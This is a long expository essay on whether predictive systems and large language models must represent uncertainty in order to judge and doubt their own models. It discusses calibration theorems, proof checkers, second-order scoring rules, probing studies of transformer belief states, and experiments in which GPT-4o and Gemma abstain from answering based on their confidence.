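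The ranges may be useful, but it is doubtful whether they measure the network's epistemic uncertainty. Edeling and Coveney chose the number of directions by checking coverage on the same held-out results, so the 90% coverage partly reflects that choice and is not an independent test. The ranges also have no separate allowance for measurement noise, so the spread in the weights has to be wide enough to cover it too. In a simpler test problem, the ranges stayed essentially the same when the training data grew from 50 points to 1,000, although epistemic uncertainty should shrink as data accumulate.

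Edeling and Coveney also applied the method to a network that writes descriptions of molecules one token at a time, somewhat like a small language model. Out of 10,000 attempts, the original network wrote 8,692 chemically valid descriptions. The number fell to 6,863 with random changes along one sensitive direction, and to 4,435 with changes along three. They were studying the network's sensitivity and did not expect to improve its predictions, because it was already fairly well calibrated. They leave the extension to language models for future work.

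Highfield, who has written with Coveney, describes how Coveney's team ran a similar test on a conventional computer model, CovidSim, which influenced British pandemic policy in 2020. The program had 940 parameters and used one value for each. The team chose 60 of them, gave each a range of plausible values, and ran the simulation thousands of times with different combinations. In one scenario, the average death toll was almost double the figure from the single run in the Imperial College report. The team learned something important about how far to trust CovidSim, even though the program did not represent uncertainty about its parameters and the researchers had to supply it.

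### A judge that uses no probabilities

Both of these methods use a probability distribution, even if it is outside the model, but a proof checker does not. Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. At its core is a small program, the kernel, that only checks proofs. If an AI system writes a proof in Lean, the kernel accepts or rejects it without estimating how likely it is to be correct. The AI system doesn't need to estimate how reliable its own proofs are either.

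People who rely on the result still have some reasons to doubt it. The manual for Lean advises treating unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious. It recommends that a trusted person write the theorem in one file, and that a separate tool then confirm that the submitted proof is of exactly that theorem, that it uses only permitted axioms, and that several independently written kernels accept it. Even then, users have to assume that Lean's logic is sound and that no single bug affects every kernel. They also have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means, since Lean can establish only that the statement has been proved. This is observer uncertainty, which Lean itself does not represent, just as a thermometer does not represent the accuracy printed on its box.

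A defender can fairly say that a proof is not a model of data. Premise 2 requires distributions only over whatever the model leaves unknown, and a complete proof leaves nothing unknown, given its axioms. The proof checker is therefore a limiting case of premise 2, not an exception. But the checker does count against the broader claim that a system can't detect its own mistakes without encoding uncertainty. An AI system that submits proofs, reads the checker's error messages and revises its work can correct itself without estimating how likely it is to be wrong. This works only for problems with an exact check, which weather forecasting lacks.

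### Where the system ends

In most of these cases, one part makes predictions and another part judges them. A defender of premise 3 can argue that the two parts make up a larger system that does represent uncertainty. The weather office might then be an example of premise 3 instead of a counterexample.

Snell and Griffiths (2025), in *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature*, give some mathematical support for this argument by showing that conformal prediction is a special case of a Bayesian procedure. That procedure has a distribution over how often future errors will exceed each past error, and conformal prediction uses only the distribution's average. In the example with 99 errors, the full distribution puts the range's true coverage at 90% on average, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. But the office's program never calculates this distribution. It sorts 99 numbers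 and picks one, so again it only acts as if it were following the Bayesian procedure.

The argument also creates a problem for critics of language models. If the system includes whatever evaluates it, then a language model together with a program that tracks its errors could represent uncertainty, and premise 4 would be false of the combination. If the system is only the predictor, then the weather program isn't judging itself. Premise 3 is about systems that judge their own models, so the weather program wouldn't refute it, but the premise would no longer show that a model without represented uncertainty can't be judged well. A critic can choose either boundary, but should use the same one for brains. In the second-order account of confidence, one part of a person's brain evaluates decisions made by another part, and nobody concludes that the person isn't judging their own decisions.

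An evaluator reasonably counts as part of a system if its result changes what the rest of the system does without a person stepping in. The evaluation is part of how the program works if the program automatically consults a second weather station whenever the range is too wide, but not if the office's staff read the range and decide whether to trust it. By this test, it doesn't matter whether the evaluator is in the same network or whether the same team built both parts.

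However, counting the evaluator as part of the system doesn't fully defend premise 3. The enlarged system holds a record of past errors, which contains none of the probability distributions that premise 2 requires over the model's unknowns, such as hidden causes or parameters. A system can therefore use its past errors to judge its own model, in at least some ways, without representing those distributions.

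### What each kind of judging requires

A model can be scored without representing uncertainty. Squared error ranks models that give no probabilities, and a separate clerk can calculate it. Measuring the strength of the evidence requires predictive probabilities, and the score that Fong and Holmes single out also requires predictions that average over the model's unknowns. These are good reasons for a statistician to want more than point predictions, but premises 1 and 2 are false if they mean that a model can't be scored without represented uncertainty.

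Doubting a model is harder without representing uncertainty. A record of past errors is enough for a general doubt, such as "this program is wrong by more than 4 degrees one day in ten". But a system that must decide whether to trust today's prediction needs some state that differs between reliable and unreliable cases, as Cotton's result shows for the calm and stormy days. That state could be a single number learned from past errors, and it could be in a separate evaluator. So doubting does require a weaker version of premise 3, which is that something in the system must track how reliable its individual predictions are.

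Choosing what to observe next is the most demanding task. None of the methods in this section does it, although a record of errors could guide a simple version. For instance, the office could send instruments wherever its errors have been largest, but this would waste effort on places where the weather is inherently noisy. It would do better to send them where its errors have been falling fastest, but it would have to observe each place several times to learn where that is.

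An agent that has to choose before trying anything has no such record. Unless a designer has already told it which test to run, it has to keep track of the open hypotheses and what each one predicts, as the earlier choice between a coin toss and an informative test showed. Premises 2 and 3 hold for this kind of judging if "distributions" includes any internal state that serves the same function.

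## Why representing uncertainty is not enough

A system seems to need to represent its uncertainty to choose what to observe next. But it can have exact probabilities for everything its model leaves uncertain and still be badly wrong about how good the model is.

Suppose the noon temperature in a valley is always 3 degrees above the seasonal average when the wind is from the south and 3 degrees below it when the wind is from the north. A weather program has no information about wind. It models each day's difference from the average as a draw from a bell curve with an unknown mean μ and a standard deviation of 1 degree. The prior for μ is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The program then records 10,000 days, half at +3 and half at −3.

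The posterior for μ has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.01. The program computed this posterior exactly, so its free energy equals the surprise. But under the model the squared errors should average about 1, and they average 9. The model gives each day a 68% chance of falling within 1 degree of the average, but no day has fallen in that range.

The program's confidence about μ does not reflect these failures, because the posterior spread in this model depends only on the number of days. Any 10,000 readings would have produced the same 0.01, even if they had fitted the model perfectly. The model is misspecified, meaning that no member of its family matches the valley. In such cases the posterior usually settles on whichever member predicts best, even if it predicts poorly. The spread measures uncertainty about which member to use, but not about whether any of them is adequate.

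Other active-inference calculations do not help if they consider only models in the same family. Bayesian model reduction would favour, by 100 to 1, fixing μ at 0, although the simpler model is just as wrong. The expected information gain from another day is about 0.00005 nats, so an agent seeking information would look elsewhere. To find the fault, the program has to compare its predictions with the outcomes. That comparison still uses represented uncertainty, because the expected average of 1 comes from the predicted spread.

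### Dawid's theorem

Being rational does not guarantee that a forecaster will notice a long run of such errors and correct for it. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) proves that a coherent forecaster must be certain in advance that it will be well calibrated in the long run. A forecaster is coherent if its probabilities obey the laws of probability, and so never recommend a set of bets that is bound to lose.

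In Dawid's setting, the forecaster gives a probability each evening for an event such as rain the next day, and learns the outcome before making the next forecast. The forecaster starts with one probability distribution over everything they might observe, and makes each forecast by conditioning it on what has happened so far. A rule then selects the days on which to test the forecasts. It can use any information available before the day's outcome, so it could pick every day, every day with a forecast near 30%, or every day after a rainy one. If the rule selects infinitely many days, the forecaster must believe with probability 1 that the gap between the average forecast and the proportion of rainy days, both taken over the selected days, shrinks to zero.

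The proof defines each day's error as the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain) minus the forecast. Under the forecaster's own probabilities, the expected error is zero whatever has happened before, so the forecaster must expect the errors to average out. Over 10,000 selected days, the typical size of the average error would be at most half a percentage point.

Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) report in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that a coherent forecaster who gets no feedback expects to be calibrated on a set of interchangeable events only if the forecaster regards those events as independent.

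Dawid found the theorem troubling. Suppose a forecaster names a median temperature every evening, and over many years the actual temperature is higher on 80% of days. By definition, the forecaster gave each day a 50% chance of exceeding its median, and that figure already took the earlier results into account. The forecaster must therefore give the next day 50% too. Raising the figure to 80% would contradict the distribution that produced the forecasts, even though it looks sensible. The valley program has the same problem, since after 10,000 days without a mild one it still gives tomorrow a 68% chance of being mild.

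The theorem implies that the forecaster must expect to be calibrated, but the forecasts may turn out not to be. Dawid also explains that if the forecaster's family of models includes the true process, and the prior does not exclude it, then under mild conditions the forecasts will almost certainly be calibrated.

If the family of models leaves out the true process, a simple calibration test may not reveal the problem. Suppose a forecaster assumes that rain is independent from day to day, but 80% of rainy days are followed by another rainy day and 80% of dry days by another dry one. Rain falls on half of all days, so the forecasts settle near 50% and look calibrated. But on days after rain, the forecaster still gives a 50% chance of rain when the true chance is 80%. The mistake shows up only in a test that looks at those days separately.

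### Must a Bayesian be arrogant?

No forecaster can be calibrated in every possible world. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved this by imagining weather that depends on the forecast. If the forecast is at most 50%, the true chance of rain is 50 percentage points higher. If it is above 50%, the true chance is 100% minus the forecast. The true chance is therefore 80% when the forecast is 30%, and 30% when the forecast is 70%, and it never equals the forecast.

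Belot argues in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* that such failures are the normal case. The idea can be illustrated by a game in which two players take turns writing the next stretch of an endless weather record, each making it as long as they like. One player tries to spoil a forecaster's calibration by writing "rain" whenever the forecast chance of rain is below 50% and "dry" otherwise. The forecast is then off by at least 50 percentage points on every day this player writes. A long enough stretch will make the forecaster's average error large on either the low forecasts or the high ones, whatever the other player has written. Topologists call a set of sequences small, or "meagre", if a spoiler can always keep the finished record out of it. In this sense, the records on which any given forecaster is calibrated form a small set.

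A coherent Bayesian represents uncertainty but is still certain of being calibrated. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013) extends this criticism to other problems, such as working out whether an endless sequence is periodic from its digits. Non-Bayesian methods also fail on such problems, but a Bayesian has to give failure a probability of zero, which Belot considers a kind of compulsory arrogance.

In one reply, *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues object to using topology to measure what is typical. By that measure, in almost every sequence of coin tosses the proportion of heads swings forever between nearly 0 and nearly 1. Someone who gave zero probability to every topologically small set would be certain of these swings, and no evidence could change their mind. This seems a decisive objection to using topological size to decide what one should believe,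 although it does not remove the Bayesian's certainty of success.

In *Bayesian Humility*, Elga proposes dropping countable additivity, the rule that the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their probabilities, so that a coherent agent can give a positive probability to never reaching the truth. But in *Deceptive Credences*, Gong, Kadane and colleagues (2021) show that some of the resulting agents become certain of falsehoods and cannot distinguish this from becoming certain of truths. Admitting beforehand that this might happen does not help them notice when it does.

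Huttegger, in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, argues that most of Belot's worry disappears if the theorems are read as claims about large but finite numbers of observations. Zaffora Blando, in *Pride and Probability*, shows that the worry does not apply to several natural classes of problem, for which reaching the truth is typical in the topological sense too. Belot also accepts that practical statisticians face no special problem. For judging a model, Dawid's finite example is more worrying than the behaviour of endless sequences, because outcomes really could exceed a system's median on 80% of days for years.

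### Checking a model from outside it

Dawid concluded that forecasters should treat their own probability distributions as tentatively as they would forecasting software. If their past forecasts were clearly miscalibrated, they should change or replace the distribution, even though doing so is incoherent. He cites the statistician George Box, who described science as building a series of Bayesian models, testing each against the world and replacing it when it no longer fits.

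Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi later made a similar case in *Philosophy and the Practice of Bayesian Statistics*. They recommend simulating new data from the fitted model and comparing it with the real data. For the valley, the squared errors in each simulated set of 10,000 days would average very close to 1, so the model would clearly fail this check if the observed average were 9. The check can be used on a single model, whereas model evidence always compares one model with another.

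One Bayesian reply is that the program should have considered more models. Suppose it had given a one-in-a-million probability to a second model with the same mean of 0 but a standard deviation of 3 degrees. Each day at +3 or −3 is about 18 times as likely under this wider model, so five such days would have been enough to make it the more probable one. The program would then have changed its forecasts through ordinary, coherent updating. Dawid's theorem requires certainty only about the forecaster's whole set of models taken together, and allows any amount of doubt about each one.

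This is a good reply for any fault that someone has foreseen, but the wider model is wrong too. Its squared errors, divided by its variance of 9, average exactly 1, so it passes the test that the original failed. It also implies that about 26% of days will fall within 1 degree of the average, but none do. The program would need another model, one with two separate peaks, and someone would have to think of it. The program can't cover every case by reserving some probability for "something else", because "something else" doesn't assign the data any particular probability, so its evidence can't be computed.

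The three-ball agent has the same limitation. If the designers had left the true rule off its list, the agent could still have become nearly certain of one of the other 80, because its odds only compare the listed rules with one another.

Defenders of coherence can also question the check. Any exact record of 10,000 temperatures is extremely improbable under any model with random noise, so low probability alone doesn't justify rejecting a model. The checker has to choose a feature to test, and usually chooses one because some alternative would explain it better. In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane asks what finite record should persuade a forecaster that they are miscalibrated, since no finite record determines a long-run average. Dawid suggests choosing the test in advance, but admits that he has no clear principles for the details and no guarantee that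 an incoherent forecaster will do better.

These objections show that checking is a matter of judgement, but it is still necessary. A set of models can be widened without end, and we often learn from a check that it needs widening. The check has to be outside the model, but it can still be part of the system. The valley program could keep a running average of its squared errors and start looking for new models whenever that average moved far from 1. The average would provide evidence against the model that the posterior for μ could never provide.

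### Why ordinary training does not reveal ignorance

A network that learns from examples faces a related problem, because ordinary training does not reward it for distinguishing noise in the world from its own ignorance. Suppose one bag contains fair coins and another contains equal numbers of two-headed and two-tailed coins. Someone draws a coin without looking at it, tosses it once and throws it away. For both bags, the best forecast is 50% heads, with an average surprise of 0.693 nats. No score on single tosses can therefore favour a network that distinguishes between the two kinds of bag.

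Two tosses of the same coin do distinguish fair coins from an equal mix of two-headed and two-tailed coins, because the tosses match half the time if the coin is fair and always if it has two identical sides. In general, the chance of two heads minus the square of the chance of heads on one toss equals the variance of the coins' individual chances of heads. This is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 for the fair coins and 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 for the mix.

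*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* defines epistemic uncertainty relative to the available experiments. By that definition, doubt about a coin from the second bag is epistemic if one can toss the same coin again, but effectively aleatoric if the coin is destroyed after one toss and nobody can examine it first.

Some engineers have tried to train networks to report uncertainty about their predicted probabilities. Instead of a single probability that a coin will land heads, such a network outputs a distribution over possible probabilities, which should be wide when the network has little information and narrow when it has a lot. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, prove that two common ways of training these networks do not reward them for reporting this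 uncertainty accurately.

The simpler method scores each probability in the distribution against the outcome and averages the scores. A network that is certain that the chance of heads is 50% has a surprise of 0.693 at each toss. A network that gives equal weight to 30% and 70% has an average surprise of 0.780, although its overall forecast is also 50%. Because the logarithm penalises spread, the network always scores best by concentrating on one value. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, it scores best by reporting complete certainty in 70%, just as it does after 7,000 heads in 10,000.

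The other method adds a penalty for moving away from a uniform distribution, much like the complexity term in free energy. The reported uncertainty depends heavily on the weight the engineer gives this penalty. In simulations, Bengs and colleagues measured uncertainty on a scale from 0 (complete certainty) to 9.967 (complete ignorance). The table shows the results for a fair coin, averaged over ten runs.

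| Weight of penalty | 10 tosses | 1,000 tosses | 100,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.1 | 7.382 | 4.869 | 1.575 |
| 1 | 9.615 | 6.430 | 3.215 |
| 10 | 9.958 | 8.190 | 4.870 |

When the penalty had a tiny weight, ten tosses were enough to produce complete certainty, but with a weight of 10, considerable uncertainty remained after 100,000 tosses. In ordinary Bayesian learning, the prior matters less as data accumulate, but here the penalty applies again to every example, so its influence does not fade. The network may also output a wide distribution for a coin it has learned is fair, because narrowing the distribution would barely improve its score.

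Both failures arise because there is no correct level of uncertainty to train the network on. An outcome can show that a forecast of rain was poor, but not how uncertain the network should have been. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) makes the same point in a more general search for suitable scores. The proofs do not rule out other methods, such as keeping a Bayesian posterior, but the spread of a posterior depends partly on the prior, which is an assumption.

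### Learning from pairs of answers

One remedy is to train a network on two independent answers to each question and score its forecast of the pair. In the example of two-headed and two-tailed coins, a network that treats every coin as fair gives each possible pair a probability of 0.25, so its surprise is 1.386. A network that correctly represents its ignorance gives two heads and two tails a probability of 0.5 each, so its surprise is 0.693, which is a better score.

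*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson et al., 2024) applies this idea to networks that write text. During training, the network predicts one answer to a question, then predicts a second after being given the first. If it has already learned how answers to the question are distributed, the first answer should not change its prediction of the second. If the prediction does change, the first answer gave the network information it lacked, much as copying helps a student who doesn't know the material.

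Suppose someone asks for a digit of π, and the answer can be phrased in twenty equally common ways. A network that hasn't learned the digit gives "That's the number six" a probability of 1/10 × 1/20, or 0.5%. After seeing that same answer, it can predict the digit but not how the next person will phrase it, so the probability rises to 5%. Dividing the earlier probability by the later one cancels out the phrasing and gives 0.1, the network's initial confidence in the digit. If it had already learned the digit, both probabilities would have been 5% and its confidence would have been 1.

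Johnson and colleagues tested a network that had learned the 236th digit of π but not the 2,506th. For the unknown digit, sampled answers had confidences such as 0.09, 0.24 and 0.29, so discarding answers with confidence far from 1 would remove them. One garbled answer had a confidence above 1, because the network assigned it a very low probability both before and after receiving it as input.

The second answer has to come from the same source as the first. Sampling an ordinary trained network twice is not enough, because a network that gives heads a 50% chance will produce matching answers half the time for either bag of coins. Most questions in a training set do not come with two independent answers, but text can sometimes serve the same purpose. For example, training on a document that records several tosses of one coin rewards a network for changing its forecast after the first toss.

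Pairs of answers to each question are enough to estimate only the mean and variance of the unknown chances. Distinguishing distributions with the same mean and variance requires three or more answers to each question, an extension known as higher-order calibration.

### Errors that no outcome reveals

A model check can find only errors that affect outcomes. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy argues in *How to Entrain Your Evil Demon* that the free-energy principle allows for errors that no check could find. On this theory, a brain gathers evidence for its own model by explaining its sensory input. For example, someone hears a rumble, infers that a train is approaching, and predicts that the noise will grow and then fade. If it does, the train explains the noise, and the noise is the main evidence for the train. Hohwy calls a model that supports itself in this way self-evidencing.

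A self-evidencing system interacts with the world only across a boundary called a Markov blanket. The boundary consists of sensory states, through which the world affects the system, and active states, through which the system affects the world. An evil demon who controlled the sensory states could produce exactly the inputs that trains and houses would produce, and the system could not tell the difference.

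A system that represents its uncertainty still cannot distinguish two hypotheses that give the same probability to every observation after every action, because no evidence will change the odds between them. If it starts by giving a 1% chance to a demon that perfectly imitates the ordinary world, it will still give that demon 1% after a lifetime of observation. Any stronger preference for the ordinary world has to come from the prior.

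Action helps with some questions about causes. Hohwy discusses an observer in a closed room who sees similar bird shadows moving together on two walls. If the observer could stop the shadows on one wall and those on the other kept moving, the shadows on the first wall would not be causing the others. That would be some evidence of a common cause, and the observer would be unlikely to get that evidence just by watching. But the observer learns the result of any action through the senses, and a demon would also be a common cause.

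Hohwy's more interesting claim is that action limits how wrong the system can be. When the system predicts that its arm will rise and acts to raise it, the demon has to supply the matching sensations. If the demon refuses, prediction errors grow, and in the long run the system does not survive. So if the system survives, something outside it must respond to its actions roughly as its model describes. The system can be wrong about what arms and taxis are made of but right that raising an arm tends to stop a taxi. Hohwy sets aside some special cases, such as a demon who ignores the system's actions and happens to guess correctly. A system that only watches is less protected from error, because it can keep revising its model to fit whatever sensations arrive.

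This protection covers only the actions a system takes, and an agent can act in ways that hide its mistakes. A forecaster who always predicts dry weather could make fewer errors by moving to a desert, without learning anything about rain. To find out whether its model is wrong, an agent has to test the model where it might fail, as the three-ball agent does when it looks for observations on which its rules disagree.

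Hohwy's sceptical argument applies to every system that learns through its senses, including people. If understanding required ruling out global error, nobody would understand anything. So Premise 5 can reasonably require only that a system be able to detect errors that affect what it observes.

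## Whether large language models encode their uncertainty and use it

According to premise 4, language models do not hold probability distributions over what their models leave unknown. They do compute probabilities for the next token, so the truth of the premise depends on whether they also represent uncertainty about anything else.

A token can have a low probability because it is likely to be wrong or because many other tokens would also be right. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with sentences about lakes. If a model gives "Finland" a probability of 5% and then writes that Vänern is the largest lake in Finland, the low probability is a warning, because the only correct country is Sweden. If the model gives "lakes" 5% and then writes "Sweden has beautiful lakes", the low probability doesn't indicate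 an error, because the other 95% may have gone to "landscapes", "cities" and other words that would also have made a true sentence.

In 2024 Farquhar and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by measuring semantic entropy. A program asks a model the same question many times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy over the groups. Suppose a model is asked which country Lake Vänern is in, and it answers "Sweden" 40% of the time, "It's in Sweden" 30%, "Vänern is in Sweden" 20% and "Norway" 10%. The entropy over wordings is 1.28 nats, but the entropy over meanings is 0.33. The measure misses consistent errors, because a model that gives the same wrong answer every time has a semantic entropy of zero.

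### Beliefs about hidden causes

Researchers can test for beliefs about hidden causes most cleanly in small networks trained on artificial data, because they can calculate what an ideal observer would believe. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) introduce the idea in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* with a process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. An observer starts reading without knowing where in the cycle the process is. After "01", the observer knows that the random digit comes next. After "10", the next digit is already fixed, but the observer can't tell whether it is 0 or 1. The observer should give 0 a 50% chance in both cases, but the uncertainty is aleatoric after "01" and epistemic after "10".

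A network could make the right prediction for the next digit without distinguishing these two cases, but it would then do worse on later digits. Shai and colleagues tested whether transformers, the type of network behind language models, keep such distinctions. They trained small transformers on more complicated processes and fitted a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates a quantity from a network's internal activity. In one process with three hidden states, the probe recovered the ideal observer's probabilities closely enough to reproduce the fractal they form when plotted. When the researchers shuffled which activity was paired with which probabilities, the probe no longer reproduced the fractal.

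Their other process produces two random bits and then a third that depends on whether the first two match. It has 36 possible belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next token. The distances between the network's representations of these states closely matched the distances between the ideal beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched the distances between next-token predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31). The network had therefore encoded more than the distribution it was trained to output.

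A follow-up paper, *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), extends this work to data with several hidden variables and finds a nearly separate representation for each. But no one can list the hidden states of the process that produces ordinary text. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) addressed this by adding a hidden variable to the text. A language model wrote ordinary text while Jerpelea pushed its internal activity in one of eight directions, arranged in a ring. At each token, the direction had a 5% chance of switching to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea then trained a smaller network on the text alone.

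A probe of the smaller network identified the current direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer and about 12.5% for guessing. Its probabilities across all the directions matched the observer's moderately well (R² = 0.49). A control network trained on text in which the direction could jump anywhere reached 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the match therefore seems to come from recognising the direction in recent words, and only a little from having learned how the direction changes.

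In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied a version of Llama 3.2 trained on ordinary text. They gave it a thousand random numbers with a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 100, then switched the mean to 700. The model's predictions soon centred on 700, but their spread widened and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. Sarfati and colleagues interpret the widening as uncertainty about what the data represent. It could also have a simpler cause, since any summary that mixed old and new numbers would have a wide spread (a standard deviation of about 224 for an equal mix).

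Their intervention is stronger evidence than a probe alone because it shows that the representation affects the predictions. The model's activity followed a curve as the inferred mean changed. When the researchers pushed the activity along that curve, the predicted mean moved and the spread stayed much closer to its proper value than when they pushed in a straight line. *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (2025) also finds internal activity that tracks the entropy of predictions, in six families of larger models.

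Of the five conditions that "encoding uncertainty" can refer to, these experiments are evidence for first-order uncertainty, meaning probabilities for alternative states of the world. They count against any version of premise 4 that says language models have no beliefs about hidden causes. But Friston's complaint that the models don't know what they don't know is about doubt, and a model could track hidden variables well without any signal of the limits of its knowledge.

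### Telling ignorance from noise

To look for such a signal, Ahdritz and colleagues took tokens about which a small model was uncertain and gave the same text to a much larger model. If the larger model was nearly certain, they labelled the small model's uncertainty epistemic, meaning due to ignorance, because the answer was evidently knowable. If the larger model was also uncertain, they treated the uncertainty as aleatoric, meaning due to noise. They then trained a linear probe to predict the label from the small model's activations alone.

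The researchers measured how well the probe separated the two kinds of example by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The probe scored above 0.9 on Wikipedia articles. After training only on Wikipedia, it still scored above 0.8 on other material, such as code. The researchers trained it on tokens with similar entropy, so its scores did not just reflect the small model's total uncertainty. They also balanced the examples so that the preceding token did not indicate which kind an example was.

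The labels are imperfect, since a large model has gaps in its own knowledge. Ahdritz and colleagues also say that their classifiers miss too many cases of ignorance in realistic text to be practical. The tokens labelled epistemic were often names, dates and technical terms, so the probe may detect only that the small model represents a specific fact as belonging in that position. Combined with high entropy, that would be a good sign of ignorance, but the model would be recognising a type of sentence rather than examining its own knowledge.

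The same researchers also tried a method that needs no larger model. They added one of the model's own guesses to the text, then repeated the original prompt. A model that hasn't learned where Vänern is, but has learned that only one country can be correct, should copy "Sweden" or "Norway" if it has just been given that answer. A model completing "Sweden has beautiful" should be less likely to copy. The method resembles the earlier one of training on pairs of answers, but doesn't require that training. It achieved an AUC of about 0.70 on LLaMA models, compared with 0.55 for entropy alone, but failed on the Pythia models, which tended to repeat whatever they were given.

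### Confidence in whole answers

Most studies of confidence use questions with a known answer. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. These models had not yet had the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, which can damage calibration. The researchers also trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. The results were good on familiar kinds of question and promising on unfamiliar kinds.

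Steyvers and Peters (2025) review the later work in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*. They emphasise that calibration is separate from sensitivity, which is how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. GPT-3.5, for example, had an AUC of 0.778 on a set of multiple-choice questions, so its confidence helped to identify which answers were right. But it was overconfident, because the probabilities it gave its answers were higher than its accuracy.

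Engineers can often correct overconfidence of this kind without changing the model's knowledge. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, calibrated GPT-4o by dividing its scores by 4.1 before the softmax. If two options' scores differ by 4.1, this lowers the confidence in the higher-scoring option from 98% to 73%. The answers stay in almost the same order of confidence, and the AUC on the calibration questions was 0.90. GPT-4o therefore carried good information about its errors, even though its raw probabilities were far too extreme.

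### Flat averages and varying accuracy

In *Descriptive versus Regulatory Uncertainty in Bounded Predictive Systems*, Gamal Eldin (2026) argues that such information is not enough. Uncertainty is descriptive if it carries information about a system's errors, and regulatory if it affects how the system's state changes or how much energy it uses. By this definition, a language model in ordinary use has no regulatory uncertainty.

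In the proof, Gamal Eldin defines the state of a language model as its weights and any persistent memory. The weights do not change while the model answers questions, so its uncertainty has no effect on them. The number of operations per token depends on the network's design and the length of the text, not on whether the answer is right. For example, a prediction that gives two tokens 50% each has an entropy of 0.693 nats, and one that gives them 99% and 1% has an entropy of 0.056 nats, but both use the same energy. During training, however, errors determine how the weights change.

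Gamal Eldin also measured the entropy of models' answers to problems of varying difficulty. In the largest test, GPT-4o-mini answered 1,000 mathematics problems at each of three difficulty levels.

| Problems | Accuracy | Average entropy per token (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 95.0% | 0.1724 |
| Intermediate competition problems | 81.9% | 0.1670 |
| Hardest competition problems | 61.8% | 0.1861 |

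Accuracy fell by 33 percentage points, while average entropy varied by only 0.019 nats. A smaller test of three Llama models had a similar result. The largest solved all six physics problems in the easiest category, with an average entropy of 0.091, and one of six in the hardest, with an average entropy of 0.102.

These averages do not show whether entropy can separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose that on the arithmetic problems every right answer had an entropy of 0.16 and every wrong one 0.40, while on the hardest problems the figures were 0.10 and 0.326. The averages would be 0.172 and 0.186, almost exactly as in the table, yet rejecting every answer with entropy above 0.25 would remove all the wrong answers and none of the right ones. Ruling this out would require comparing individual answers, and Gamal Eldin has not yet reported that analysis.

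The measure could also hide a strong signal. If a solution has 200 tokens and the model gives two options equal probability at two of them, this adds only 0.007 nats to the average. Gamal Eldin acknowledges this dilution and several other limits. The entropies use only the ten most probable tokens, the large test covers only mathematics, and the paper does not report how much entropy varied within each level. The small test had six problems per category, which was enough to establish that the averages were practically equal for the largest model but not for the others. An earlier version of the paper concluded that entropy cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The current version withdraws that claim and notes that other researchers have found entropy-based measures that do so better than chance.

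These problems do not refute the theoretical argument, but its conclusion is narrower than it sounds. A monkey that declines a difficult trial is using its uncertainty even if it learns nothing from the trial. Likewise, a language model can use its uncertainty by producing different text, without any change to its weights. Gamal Eldin grants that uncertainty may affect behaviour within a conversation, and treats this as a boundary case. The proof establishes that a model with fixed weights cannot store what it might have learned from its mistakes. The energy condition matters less here, because the argument about judging models does not require errors to use more energy.

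### Declining to answer

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether language models use their confidence, in an experiment similar to those on monkeys. They first gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each and recorded its confidence in the option it chose. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option to abstain. In the first round, GPT-4o answered 63.7% correctly. In the second, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and abstained on 56.6%.

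GPT-4o's confidence in the first round predicted its abstentions in the second. The effect was about ten times as large as the effect of the question's difficulty, its subject matter or how easily a search could find relevant information. This helps to rule out that GPT-4o was just avoiding certain kinds of question. The researchers measured confidence before GPT-4o could abstain, so the option to abstain can't have produced the confidence signal.

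However, GPT-4o did not use the signal very well. It declined more than half of the questions, but its accuracy on the rest was 69%, only slightly higher than before. If its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones as well here as on the calibration questions, declining the 57% of questions on which it was least confident would probably have raised its accuracy above 90%.

Kumaran and colleagues tested for causation in Gemma 3, an open model whose internal activity they could alter. They measured how its activity differed between high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted that difference while it answered new ones. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions when they shifted its activity towards low confidence, and on 7.0% when they shifted it towards high confidence. Showing that a system uses its uncertainty requires this kind of intervention.

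The researchers defined confidence for this purpose as the probability of the best answer minus the probability of abstaining, so the direction they found may partly represent a tendency to abstain. If so, it is unsurprising that adding the direction changed how often the model abstained. They calculate that about two-thirds of the effect passed through shifts in confidence, but they measured those shifts partly by the probability of abstaining, so this estimate has the same problem.

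Gemma's confidence also predicted its accuracy poorly, with an AUC of 0.62. A model can thus rely heavily on an internal confidence signal that is a poor predictor of whether it is right. GPT-4o, by contrast, seems to have had a good signal in this experiment but used it poorly.

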